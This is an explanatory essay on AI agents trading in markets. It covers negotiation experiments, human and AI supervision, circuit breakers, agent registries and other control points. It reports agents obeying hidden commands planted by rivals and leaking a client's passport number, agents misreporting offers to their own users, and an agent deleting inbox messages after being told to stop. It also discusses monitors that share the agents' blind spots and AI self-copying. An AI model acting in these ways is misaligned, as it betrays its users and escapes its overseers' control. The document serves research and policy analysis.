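Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time depending on the model and market. Even in the least biased case, GPT-4.1 chose the third offer only 13.3 percent of the time. This does no harm if the offers are equally good. If they differ in quality, it rewards businesses for answering quickly instead of offering something better, and a small dairy with a slow agent might never be considered.

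Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses cheat by inventing awards, spreading false warnings about rivals or hiding commands to the customer's agent in their own descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models were much easier to manipulate, and hidden commands often led them to send every payment to the cheating business. In Liu's tests, models obeyed hidden commands in the other side's messages 5 to 57 percent of the time. One model gave away its client's passport number and home address in response to a fake compliance check.

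Ordinary persuasion can work too. In Project Vend (2025), Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its office. Employees talked it into giving discounts, and it sold some goods at a loss.

The difference between Sonnet 4.5 and the weaker models suggests that developers can make agents much harder to fool. But people who can only afford a weak agent may be at a disadvantage both because it negotiates worse and because it is easier to fool.

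### The report back

After a negotiation, the dairy's owner relies partly on her agent's account to decide what to do next. If it reports that the schools refused to pay more than 45 cents when they had offered 48, she may lower her price for every other buyer.

In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents misled or wrongly pressured their own users in 14.3 percent of negotiations. In most of these cases, the agent reported the other side's offers falsely or incompletely. The rate ranged from 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Even among users who left everything to the agent, the rate was 8.6 percent. One agent told such a user it would make a counteroffer, but accepted the other side's proposal and then blamed "the system".

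Agents that misled their users earned neither more nor less than the others, so users can't tell from a good price whether their agent reported honestly. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often real people would catch the errors. People could check a report against a complete record of the negotiation, but only if they had access to one and time to read it.

### Whom the agent serves

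In Magentic Marketplace, customers lost out because their agents made mistakes. Commercial agents may also have reasons to favour someone else. Suppose one buyer offers the dairy 50 cents a litre for its milk, and another offers 49 but pays the agent's maker a commission. If the agent recommends the second buyer, the dairy's owner loses a cent a litre and is unlikely to find out. None of the bargaining experiments described above gave agents this kind of conflict of interest, so a perfect score in them would not show that a commercial agent puts its user first.

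Human agents in America already have a legal duty to be loyal, stay within their authority, keep secrets, deal honestly and work diligently. Liu notes that several legal scholars want developers to design AI agents to meet similar duties. People could also avoid a developer's commercial influence by running an open-weight model themselves. But Zhu and colleagues point out that a consumer with a small model on a phone may be negotiating against a merchant with a much larger one in a data centre.

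### When an assistant shapes what people want

An agent can do exactly what its owner wants and still leave her with little real say if it also shapes what she wants. The dairy's agent might persuade the owner that selling the herd is her own idea, and then sell it as she asks.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) look for early signs of this in conversations with Claude. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill doesn't count unless people need it to see clearly, judge for themselves or act on their values. Someone who lets an agent do all their haggling could therefore remain fully empowered in this sense.

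Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely reveals a person's true values. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. Severe cases of handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

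Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048 percent of conversations, people appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and often appeared to have acted on them. In 0.018 percent, they had taken actions that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message Claude wrote and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because people may not notice the harm or return to mention it. But these were conversations with a chatbot, so they don't show how often an agent that buys and sells for people would change what they want.

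In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only when people had acted against their values or judgement, often with signs of regret. Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the raters would have judged a more careful answer.

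Developers who train agents to earn good ratings could unintentionally reward this behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores possible answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They used it to choose among up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the rest, so selecting answers with the model neither worsened the problem much nor corrected it.

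Davidson expects exploitation by AI to correct itself, because people who are exploited will visibly do badly and others will copy those who flourish. That could work when the harm is obvious, such as a ruined marriage or an empty bank account. It is less likely to work when people are pleased with bad advice or can't tell that a better agent would have got them more.

### Equal budgets for everyone's agents

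Even a loyal and skilful agent can bargain only with what its owner has. If nobody needs a dairy farmer's milk and the farmer has no savings, the farmer's agent has nothing to offer. One proposal is to give every agent the same amount to spend.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island's resources by auction. Everyone gets the same number of clamshells to bid with, and the auction succeeds if nobody would rather have another person's share. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI agents. They suggest giving each user's agent an equal amount of a virtual currency, so that all users start with the same purchasing power.

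Suppose a hospital kitchen and a school kitchen share 10 early and 20 late deliveries a month. The hospital values an early delivery at three points and a late one at one point, while the school values every delivery at one point. Prices adjust until the agents have spent their credits and claimed every delivery. The table shows the results with equal budgets of 100 credits, with unequal budgets, and when the school's agent wrongly assumes that the school has the hospital's preferences.

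| Case | Price of early / late delivery | Hospital receives | School receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | 10 / 5 credits | 10 early (30 points) | 20 late (20 points) |
| Hospital has 400 credits, school 100 | 30 / 10 credits | 10 early, 10 late (40 points) | 10 late (10 points) |
| Equal budgets, school's agent misreads its wishes | 12 / 4 credits | 5 early, 10 late (25 points) | 5 early, 10 late (15 points) |

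With equal budgets, neither kitchen would prefer the other's deliveries, and both do better than they would by splitting each type evenly. Giving the hospital four times as many credits halves what the school receives. Several divisions are possible in the last case. The table shows an even one, in which the misunderstanding leaves both kitchens worse off than in the first case.

An auction like this also makes haggling skill matter less, because every agent pays the same prices. The school's agent can't reveal a secret limit to a clever seller or accept a poor first offer. It still has to understand what the school wants, so a more capable agent can get a better result with the same budget.

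The credits would have to be separate from ordinary money, or rich users could buy more of them. The organiser would also have to stop people from claiming several budgets by registering several agents. Equal budgets can be unfair as well, since a hospital may need more than a school through no choice of its own.

The greatest difficulty is deciding what goes into the auction. A city could auction delivery slots on its own streets this way, and a public data centre could auction computing time. But private owners of farmland or power stations would have little reason to accept credits they couldn't spend elsewhere, unless a law required them to or someone paid them in ordinary money.

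## What human supervisors can check

An owner who can't rely on her agent's report has to check its work another way. A supervisor can approve each act beforehand, watch the agent work and stop it if necessary, or review its acts afterwards. Firms use all three methods with human staff, but each is harder to apply to agents that have nearly twelve dealings a second.

### Before, during and afterwards

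Approval beforehand gives the best protection against irreversible mistakes, such as sending spoiled milk to a hospital, but it makes every dealing wait for a person. Suppose a careful check, including a call to the farm, takes a supervisor twelve minutes. The wholesaler's five supervisors can then review 200 dealings in an eight-hour day, and replacing the lettuce takes at least twelve minutes instead of four seconds.

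Monitoring lets the agents keep their speed. But if a supervisor needs thirty seconds to notice a fault and press a button, the agents complete about 350 more dealings first. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically for this reason. An agent may also ignore the order to stop. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

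People can review AI systems' decisions afterwards without delaying them. This works for mistakes that can be undone, such as overpaying for lettuce, where a reviewer can get a refund. It comes too late for permanent harm, such as the closure of a farm.

People can supervise risky actions more closely than routine ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents carry out routine, reversible actions on their own and keep a log, notify the user of medium-risk actions, and wait for approval before irreversible or expensive ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that each request for permission should show whether the user could undo the action. Matching supervision to the risk of each action works less well when harm builds up from many small steps. A wholesaler can easily reverse one cancelled milk order, but a month of cancelled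 orders may close the dairy.

### Finding a hundred harmful dealings in a million

If 1 in 10,000 of the wholesaler's dealings is harmful, there are 100 harmful dealings a day. Supervisors who pick their 200 daily reviews at random see 0.02 percent of all dealings and find a harmful one about every 50 days, during which about 5,000 harmful dealings go through.

An AI filter can help supervisors find many more harmful dealings. Suppose it flags 10,000 dealings a day, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones. Of the flagged dealings, 0.9 percent are harmful, so supervisors who review 200 of them a day find 1.8 harmful ones on average, ninety times as many as they would by reviewing dealings at random. They still miss more than 98 a day, because reviewing everything the filter flags would take 250 people.

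The firm could also block every flagged dealing without review. This would stop 90 harmful dealings and 9,910 harmless ones, about 1 percent of its trade. It would be worthwhile only if a harmful dealing did more than about 110 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one.

How much the supervisors gain from finding a harmful dealing depends on its cause. If the 100 harmful dealings come from 100 unrelated mistakes, finding two of them leaves the other 98. If they all come from one fault in the pricing agent, the supervisors need to find only one to trace the fault and correct it. With the filter, finding one would take little more than half a day on average. Shared faults are more likely among copies of one agent than among two hundred clerks with their own habits, so sampling could work better with agents than with people. But this works only if someone at the firm, or at the company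 that rents out the agent, knows how to repair it.

### When the filter has the same blind spots

A filter is useful only if it catches the agents' mistakes. Suppose 60 of the 100 harmful dealings involve forged food-safety certificates that neither the buying agent nor the filter detects. The filter still flags 90 percent of the other 40, so its 10,000 flags include 36 harmful dealings, and the supervisors find 0.72 a day instead of 1.8. They never find a forged certificate, because they see only what the filter flags. Random review would find one about every 83 days. If the filter missed all 100 harmful dealings, the supervisors would find none of them and would do better reviewing dealings at random.

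The supervisors can't tell from their own results that this is happening, because they would also find fewer problems if the agents had improved. They could use 50 of their 200 reviews to check dealings the filter did not flag, but they would then find a forged certificate only about once every eleven months. Planting fake certificates would reveal the weakness within days, if someone had thought to test for it.

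*Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that using AI to check AI creates false confidence for this reason. How serious the problem is depends on how often the two AIs fail together, and a test in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some indication. In it, 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands while doing coding work. Partway through, the organisers replaced one command with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while an AI check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

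People caught few of the dangerous commands that the AI check missed. They refused about 15 percent of those it blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5 percent) it let through. The same commands seem to have been hard for both to recognize as dangerous. Having a person review whatever the AI check allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

An AI supervisor can also fail along with the agent it supervises. Anthropic repeated its office shop experiment with better models and a second agent as "CEO", and the shop did much better. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that the same system, at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Developers now commonly use one language model to monitor another, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor,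 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### How people review in practice

The calculation for the wholesaler assumes that supervisors recognise every harmful dealing they review. If they caught only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, they would find about one every four days instead of 1.8 a day. They might do better, since they spend twelve minutes on each dealing.

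Many users of coding agents spend very little time on each request. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The test with the planted command is better evidence, because refusing was always the right answer. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic used the results to justify making its AI check the default.

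In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners likewise described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Other users lack the information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. Some cases involved both.

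Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub in 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of contributions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

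Yu and colleagues think the reviewers probably grew used to approving, partly because those whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and the study did not directly measure the code's quality. The study therefore shows that people check agents less closely as they gain experience with them, but not that they check too little.

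### The rising relative cost of checking

The wholesaler could hire more reviewers, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that checking will increasingly limit what firms can safely do. Computing power and data make it cheaper for agents to do a task, while checking the result still takes human time and experience. The paper gives the cost of verifying a task as

c = w × t/S

where w is the expert's pay, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was good, and S is the expert's experience. The wholesaler can tell within a day whether lettuce arrived fresh, but may need a year to see whether a new pricing rule drives small farms out of business. With the same expert, the formula makes the second check 365 times as expensive. The expert doesn't spend the whole year watching, but the paper counts all of it because someone is responsible for any undetected error during that time.

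Experienced people can often predict an outcome without waiting for it, but they also earn more. If a veteran buyer does a check in a third of the time a novice needs but earns four times as much, the check costs a third more.

The paper defines a measurability gap between what agents can do and what people can check:

Δm = m_A − m_H

Here m_A is the share of tasks that agents can do for less than a person's wage, and m_H is the share whose results people can check at an acceptable cost. Suppose the wholesaler has 100 kinds of task, of which agents can cheaply do 80 and people can afford to check 50. The gap is then 30 percentage points, but agents may do more than 30 tasks without affordable checks. If agents can't yet do ten of the tasks that people can check, only 40 tasks are both automated and checkable, and the other 40 automated tasks are not. The paper predicts that firms will automate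 such tasks anyway, because they keep the savings while others bear much of the risk.

Fewer people may also learn how to check agents' work. Experts develop their judgement through years of routine work, and if agents take over that work, nobody gains the experience to replace experts who retire. The paper calls this the missing junior loop. It cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI mainly replaced work, while employment was stable or growing where AI mainly assisted workers. Current experts may add to the shortage by recording what they know, since AI developers can use those records to train systems that replace the experts.

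To narrow the gap, the paper proposes tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals that experts can read quickly, and cryptographic records that let people audit its actions. New experts could train on simulated cases. Developers could design agents to act cautiously when supervision fails, and governments could make firms liable for the harm their agents cause, so that skipping checks would no longer save them money.

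The paper's argument depends partly on how it defines verification. The paper counts a check as ordinary work once a machine can do it reliably, as with a software test, so any remaining verification is human by definition. The practical question is how much remains. If a public registry let software confirm every food-safety certificate, the supervisors could stop checking certificates and spend their time on other risks. The gap will widen only if agents take on new kinds of work faster than such tools appear.

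### How supervising wears away skill

Experts who keep their jobs may also lose skills when they only supervise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared when the system fails and they are needed most.

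Endsley and Kiris described a related problem in 1995, in which people who passively monitor a system find it hard to take over. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at several medical centres linked AI assistance in colonoscopies to a loss of skill among the doctors who perform them. These doctors still did the examinations themselves, so the study does not directly measure what happens to people who supervise autonomous agents. It was also observational, so other changes may also have contributed to the loss. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but this is little evidence of how well they would spot an agent's mistakes.

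A study of experienced developers who supervised coding agents is closer to the wholesaler's case. The developers tended to assume that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues worry that AI developers will train agents on such approvals. If tired supervisors approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, agents may learn to write more of them, which would make careful checking even less likely.

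Supervisors should record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, so that its answer doesn't influence theirs. Developers could group related actions for a single review and leave mechanical checks to software. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. Supervisors should not benefit when a deal goes through or have to meet a target for the number they process.

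A firm can also test whether its supervisors are paying attention by planting known errors, much as airports insert images of threats into baggage scans. Supervisors who miss the errors could take a break or retrain. Spending less time on each review is another warning sign, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking review times is a form of workplace surveillance.

These measures come from earlier research on automation and decision-making, and nobody has yet shown how well they work together for AI agents. They also take up some of the reviewing time they are meant to protect. If each of the wholesaler's supervisors spends one working day in five buying by hand, the average number of reviews falls from 200 to 160 a day, and the harmful dealings they find fall from 1.8 to 1.44. The practice is worthwhile only if it makes them noticeably better at the remaining reviews, or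 able to take over when the agents fail.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that agents act, whereas search engines return pages for the user to judge, and that agents change faster than people can learn their weaknesses.

### Supervision by exception

People can influence dealings without checking each one. A company's board sets aims and limits, appoints managers and reads audits, but doesn't approve every purchase. A court hears only the disputes people bring to it, yet its rulings affect many other dealings because people want to avoid losing a similar case. The wholesaler's supervisors could likewise set limits on prices and suppliers, and reserve their 200 reviews for samples and complaints.

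Some evidence suggests that this suits people better than constant approval. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes and 3 percent of individual requests, so they seem to engage more with larger decisions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but also interrupt it more often. Neither finding shows that users intervene at the right moments.

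Penalties can make a few checks a stronger deterrent. If supervisors catch 1.8 of every 100 harmful dealings, a supplier has no financial reason to cause one when the fine is more than about 56 times what the supplier would gain from it. With random review alone, the fine would have to be 5,000 times the gain, which few suppliers could pay. In either case, the fine has to fall on someone who can change how the agent behaves.

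Complaints could be even more useful. If the victims of one in ten harmful dealings complained, the supervisors would hear of ten cases a day. But victims can complain only if they know that something went wrong. The owner of the small dairy might notice that orders had stopped without learning that an insurance agent's premium was the cause. There could also be too many complaints. If agents disputed one dealing in a thousand, the supervisors would receive 1,000 cases a day, five times as many as they could review.

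Setting firm limits in advance is hard. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60 percent of the unrequested ones. Others first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private data, and blocked only about 40 percent. In 114 of their 140 rules, they told the agent to ask each time, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. They still felt as much in control as the people who reviewed every action.

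The two groups were not fully comparable, because Yan assigned all later recruits to the group that set rules. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Even so, the result suggests that people don't gain much from the chance to set limits if they put off the decision. Yan suggests more specific rules, such as ones based on the amount or the recipient. A board has an advantage because it can take advice and discuss a limit before adopting it.

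Boards and courts work best when people can understand the records and the parties can still reverse or compensate for the harm by the time a case reaches them. Machine markets may meet neither condition. Agents in the experiment by Pan and colleagues often misreported negotiations to their own users, and a four-second deal can set off many others before anyone objects. Boards also rely on auditors who are independent of management. The wholesaler's auditing agent belongs to a separate accountancy firm, but if it runs on the same model as the buying agent, it may accept the same forged certificates.

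The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the law assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks. Agents adapt as they work, so a regulator that checks only intermittently may miss what they do between checks. The EU has also delayed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

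Finally, directors and judges usually have years of experience in business or law before they oversee others. The wholesaler's current supervisors may have similar experience in buying, but their successors will have it only if the firm keeps some buying work for people to learn from.

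## Rules and control points in markets run by machines

Supervisors who can't review every transaction can still limit what any one transaction can do, if they control the market where it takes place. Stock and futures exchanges have done this for years. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC 2010) tightened its rules on automated trading, it cited an estimate that high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, accounted for more than half of the trading volume in American shares. Their programs are far simpler than today's AI agents, but no other machines have dealt mainly with one another for as long.

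### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) spent almost five months reconstructing one bad afternoon of trading, and published their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Worries about Greek debt had already made buyers scarce that day. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price.

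High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised trading volume without bringing in new buyers. The selling program reacted only to volume. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next minute was 900. If traders exchanged the same contracts repeatedly until volume reached 50,000, the target rose to 4,500. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

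At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the futures price began to recover, but many shares kept falling for a few more minutes because automated traders had withdrawn. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40, some at a cent and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

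CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume. It credited its five-second trading pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the official report also dates the recovery from the pause. The safeguard didn't require anyone at the exchange to work out the cause, which no person could have done in five seconds.

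### Price bands, pauses and checks on brokers

American exchanges now apply similar limits to individual shares. Software sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes and blocks trades outside it. For a large company's share at $25, the band is 5 percent either way, from $23.75 to $26.25. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the committee that runs this system, counts 97,195 times a share reached the edge and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 per trading day. In roughly nine cases out of ten, the price moved back without a pause.

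Some rules also halt trading across the whole market. According to the investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens near the end of the day. A fall of 20 percent closes the market until the next day.

Exchanges have had to extend these limits as trading moves into the night. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved bands of 20 percent or more between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., with a planned start on 6 December 2026. Trading in a share won't pause automatically when its price reaches a band, but the exchange that lists the share can halt trading until the night session ends.

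The SEC's 2010 rule was meant to stop bad orders before they reached the market, whereas bands limit the damage afterward. Some brokers had been letting customers use the broker's exchange identification code, so that a customer's program could trade directly without any check by the broker. Under the rule, software controlled by the broker has to screen each order first and reject those that look mistaken or exceed a credit or capital limit. The broker is legally responsible for all trading under its code.

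Knight Capital, a large trading firm, was subject to this rule when it lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC (2013) found that Knight had left a defective, unused function in its order-sending software. A botched update activated the function, and the software no longer registered when an order had been filled. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders, nearly 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the system with those coming in. It had financial limits, but they couldn't stop orders that took the firm as a whole past its own thresholds.

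Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The SEC fined the firm $12 million, far less than it had already lost. The risk of a ruinous loss had not made Knight careful enough, so a regulator would probably have had to test the firm's checks to prevent the failure.

### Why food is harder to halt than shares

Price bands work because people can set them using only a recent price, and software can enforce them without identifying why the price is moving. But shares are unusually easy to control this way because a share is the same wherever it trades, seventeen exchanges follow the same plan, and an exchange can cancel a trade in the evening with little harm to most of those involved.

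Cryptocurrency markets lack several of these advantages. A crash in October 2025 destroyed about $19.3 billion in value and closed bets made with borrowed money in at least 1.6 million accounts, according to SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a law firm's review. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* contrasts these venues with traditional markets, which built circuit breakers after their own crashes. In crypto, prices form on many exchanges with inconsistent practices. The cause of the crash is still disputed, so a shared halt might not have prevented it.

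The wholesaler's trade would be even harder to control. Each contract for lettuce differs in quality, place and date, so there may be no recent price to set a band around. Agents can deal with a farm's agent without using an exchange. A regulator can't cancel a delivery once schoolchildren have eaten the food. A band also catches only sudden price movements. No price limit would have stopped the small dairy from losing its contract over a slightly higher insurance premium.

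### An economy with a boundary around it

One response is to build a separate market for agents that people can close off when something goes wrong. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy can be intentional, designed by people for a purpose, or it can emerge as firms adopt agents one by one. It can also be more or less permeable, depending on how easily events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa. An unplanned, fully permeable sandbox economy amounts to agents taking part in the ordinary economy, and Tomašev and colleagues think events are heading roughly that way.

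More separation between the agents' markets and the human economy would protect people mainly from contagion, such as a flash crash among agents that spreads to wages, savings or food. The agents could trade in their own currency, with limits on how much anyone can exchange for ordinary money and some human oversight of the exchange.

Suppose the wholesaler's agents normally spend the equivalent of $60,000 a day and may convert up to $100,000. If the buying agent goes wrong as Knight's software did, the firm can lose no more than $100,000 before the next day. But if frost doubles the cost of a day's food to $120,000, the agents can't pay for the last sixth of it until a person raises the limit. The limit causes the most trouble on days like this, when fast agents are also most useful.

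Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully sealed economy would be useless, since its value lies in what it delivers to people outside. Insulation also weakens as more of the economy moves inside. If nearly all food went through the agents' market, a crisis there would be a food crisis, whatever currency the agents used. No single firm or regulator decides how permeable the market is. A wholesaler that accepts the limit loses business to one whose agents pay in dollars, so no firm would gain much from the limit without a common rule.

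### Registering agents

Several of the control points proposed for AI agents depend on knowing which agent is which. Estonia has gone further than most countries in this area. According to Teige (2026) in *Estonia's Code for AI*, its cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would let people register an "agent code" for software acting on their behalf. A shared register would show the authorities whom an agent is acting for. The government first planned to include companies and allow several agents per person, but has narrowed the plan to individuals, with one agent each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). Experts have warned that the plan could create security risks and still miss its goals.

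The United States has no general register of AI agents. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, and wants agents to act as fiduciaries, meaning in their users' interests, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for identifying even its own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Private bodies may develop a way to identify agents first. GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, and FIDO, an industry group that sets log-in standards, are working on verified identities and human approval, according to McConvey (2026) in *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector*.

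An agent can avoid registration by passing as a person. Most orders that agents placed on Forter's network went through ordinary web pages, where a shop may not know that the customer is software. Registration therefore has much more effect if banks, shops and registries can recognise unregistered agents and refuse to deal with them.

A register also has to define what counts as one agent, which is difficult when agents can be copied. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated a market with eight customers, sixteen route-planning agents and an exact copy of each agent's planning skill. The market had 40 participants if each copy counted as a new supplier, but 24 if it counted as extra capacity licensed from the original's owner. The copies did the same work in both cases, but the counting rule changed who owed the work and who was paid for it. Estonia's limit of one agent per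 person could stop a rich owner from outnumbering everyone else, but not if a thousand copies can share one code.

### A person who answers for each agent

Stock exchanges don't need to identify every program, because a broker is responsible for any program that trades under its broker code. Courts have started to apply the same idea to AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. It also cites California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks, including the break-in at Hugging Face. That case will test how far a developer is responsible for inadequate safeguards.

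Legislatures and courts control liability, but owners can avoid it by putting an agent in a company with no assets or in a country that doesn't enforce foreign judgments. Liability also works badly when several firms contribute to one harm. The dairy's owner would have to decide whether to sue the wholesaler, the insurer, the software firm or the company that trained the model, and each could truthfully say that its own agent had done its job.

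Most duties under the European Union's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that agents don't automatically count as high-risk. The high-risk class covers safety components of certain products and eight areas of use, such as education and the administration of justice, so an agent that buys lettuce would probably fall outside it.

### Limits on payments, and records

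Banks and card companies can refuse a payment without understanding the deal behind it. A prepaid card with $200 on it limits what an agent can spend, even if the agent ignores its instructions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, has users digitally sign a "mandate" that can include a maximum price, so a shop or bank can check the purchase against the mandate.

Knight's losses suggest that a cap on each payment does little if an agent can make a million payments. An owner can also get around a cap on each agent by running a thousand copies. To limit the total, a bank has to know which agents belong to the same owner, which again requires registration. Agents can also avoid a bank's limits by paying in cryptocurrency, as they do over x402, or by trading services directly. But at some point they usually need ordinary money to pay a farmer or a landlord, and a limit is easier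 to enforce at that point.

Records let people reconstruct what happened and decide who pays. In 2010 the SEC also proposed a single audit trail for orders and trades across all American securities markets, which the industry has since built. Nothing comparable covers agents' dealings in general. Each firm keeps its own logs and can usually decide how long to keep them, and agents that deal outside a monitored platform may leave no record outsiders can see. Even when logs are complete, someone with the authority to stop the machine has to read them, as Knight's 97 emails showed.

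### Legal limits that software checks

Brokers' automatic checks cover amounts and obvious mistakes. Blycha and colleagues propose extending such checks to legal requirements. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. A legal document that software can evaluate would be cryptographically attached to this object. Before the wholesaler's agent ordered milk, software could check whether the agent had authority to buy, whether the amount was within its limit and whether the order complied with the food-safety law in force that day. Withdrawing the agent's authority would act as a "legal kill switch".

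They argue that current technical standards do not close this gap. A protocol can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to grant the permission.

Software can check amounts much more dependably than legality. It can compare $5,000 with a limit of $4,000, but whether a contract is unfair to a small farm depends on facts that lawyers argue about for years. AULA allows for clauses that need interpretation as well as fixed ones. If an AI model interprets them, it may miss the same problems as the agent it is checking. The kill switch ends an agent's authority but doesn't stop the program, so it works only when partners look up the agent's status and refuse to deal with it.

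AULA is still a proposal. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. The open questions they name include how to govern the registry and how to test AULA in practice.

### Chips and electricity

No agent can run without computing hardware and power, so these are the hardest control points to avoid. Their supply is also concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and the United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022, though it has repeatedly changed the terms. Data centre operators can cut off a customer. Some controls are also moving into the hardware. Blycha and colleagues mention a system that Nvidia launched in September 2026, which can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its assigned space.

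However, capable models can increasingly run on smaller machines. Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic research from October 2026 and warn that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Switching off a single machine would not stop an agent spread over thousands of ordinary computers.

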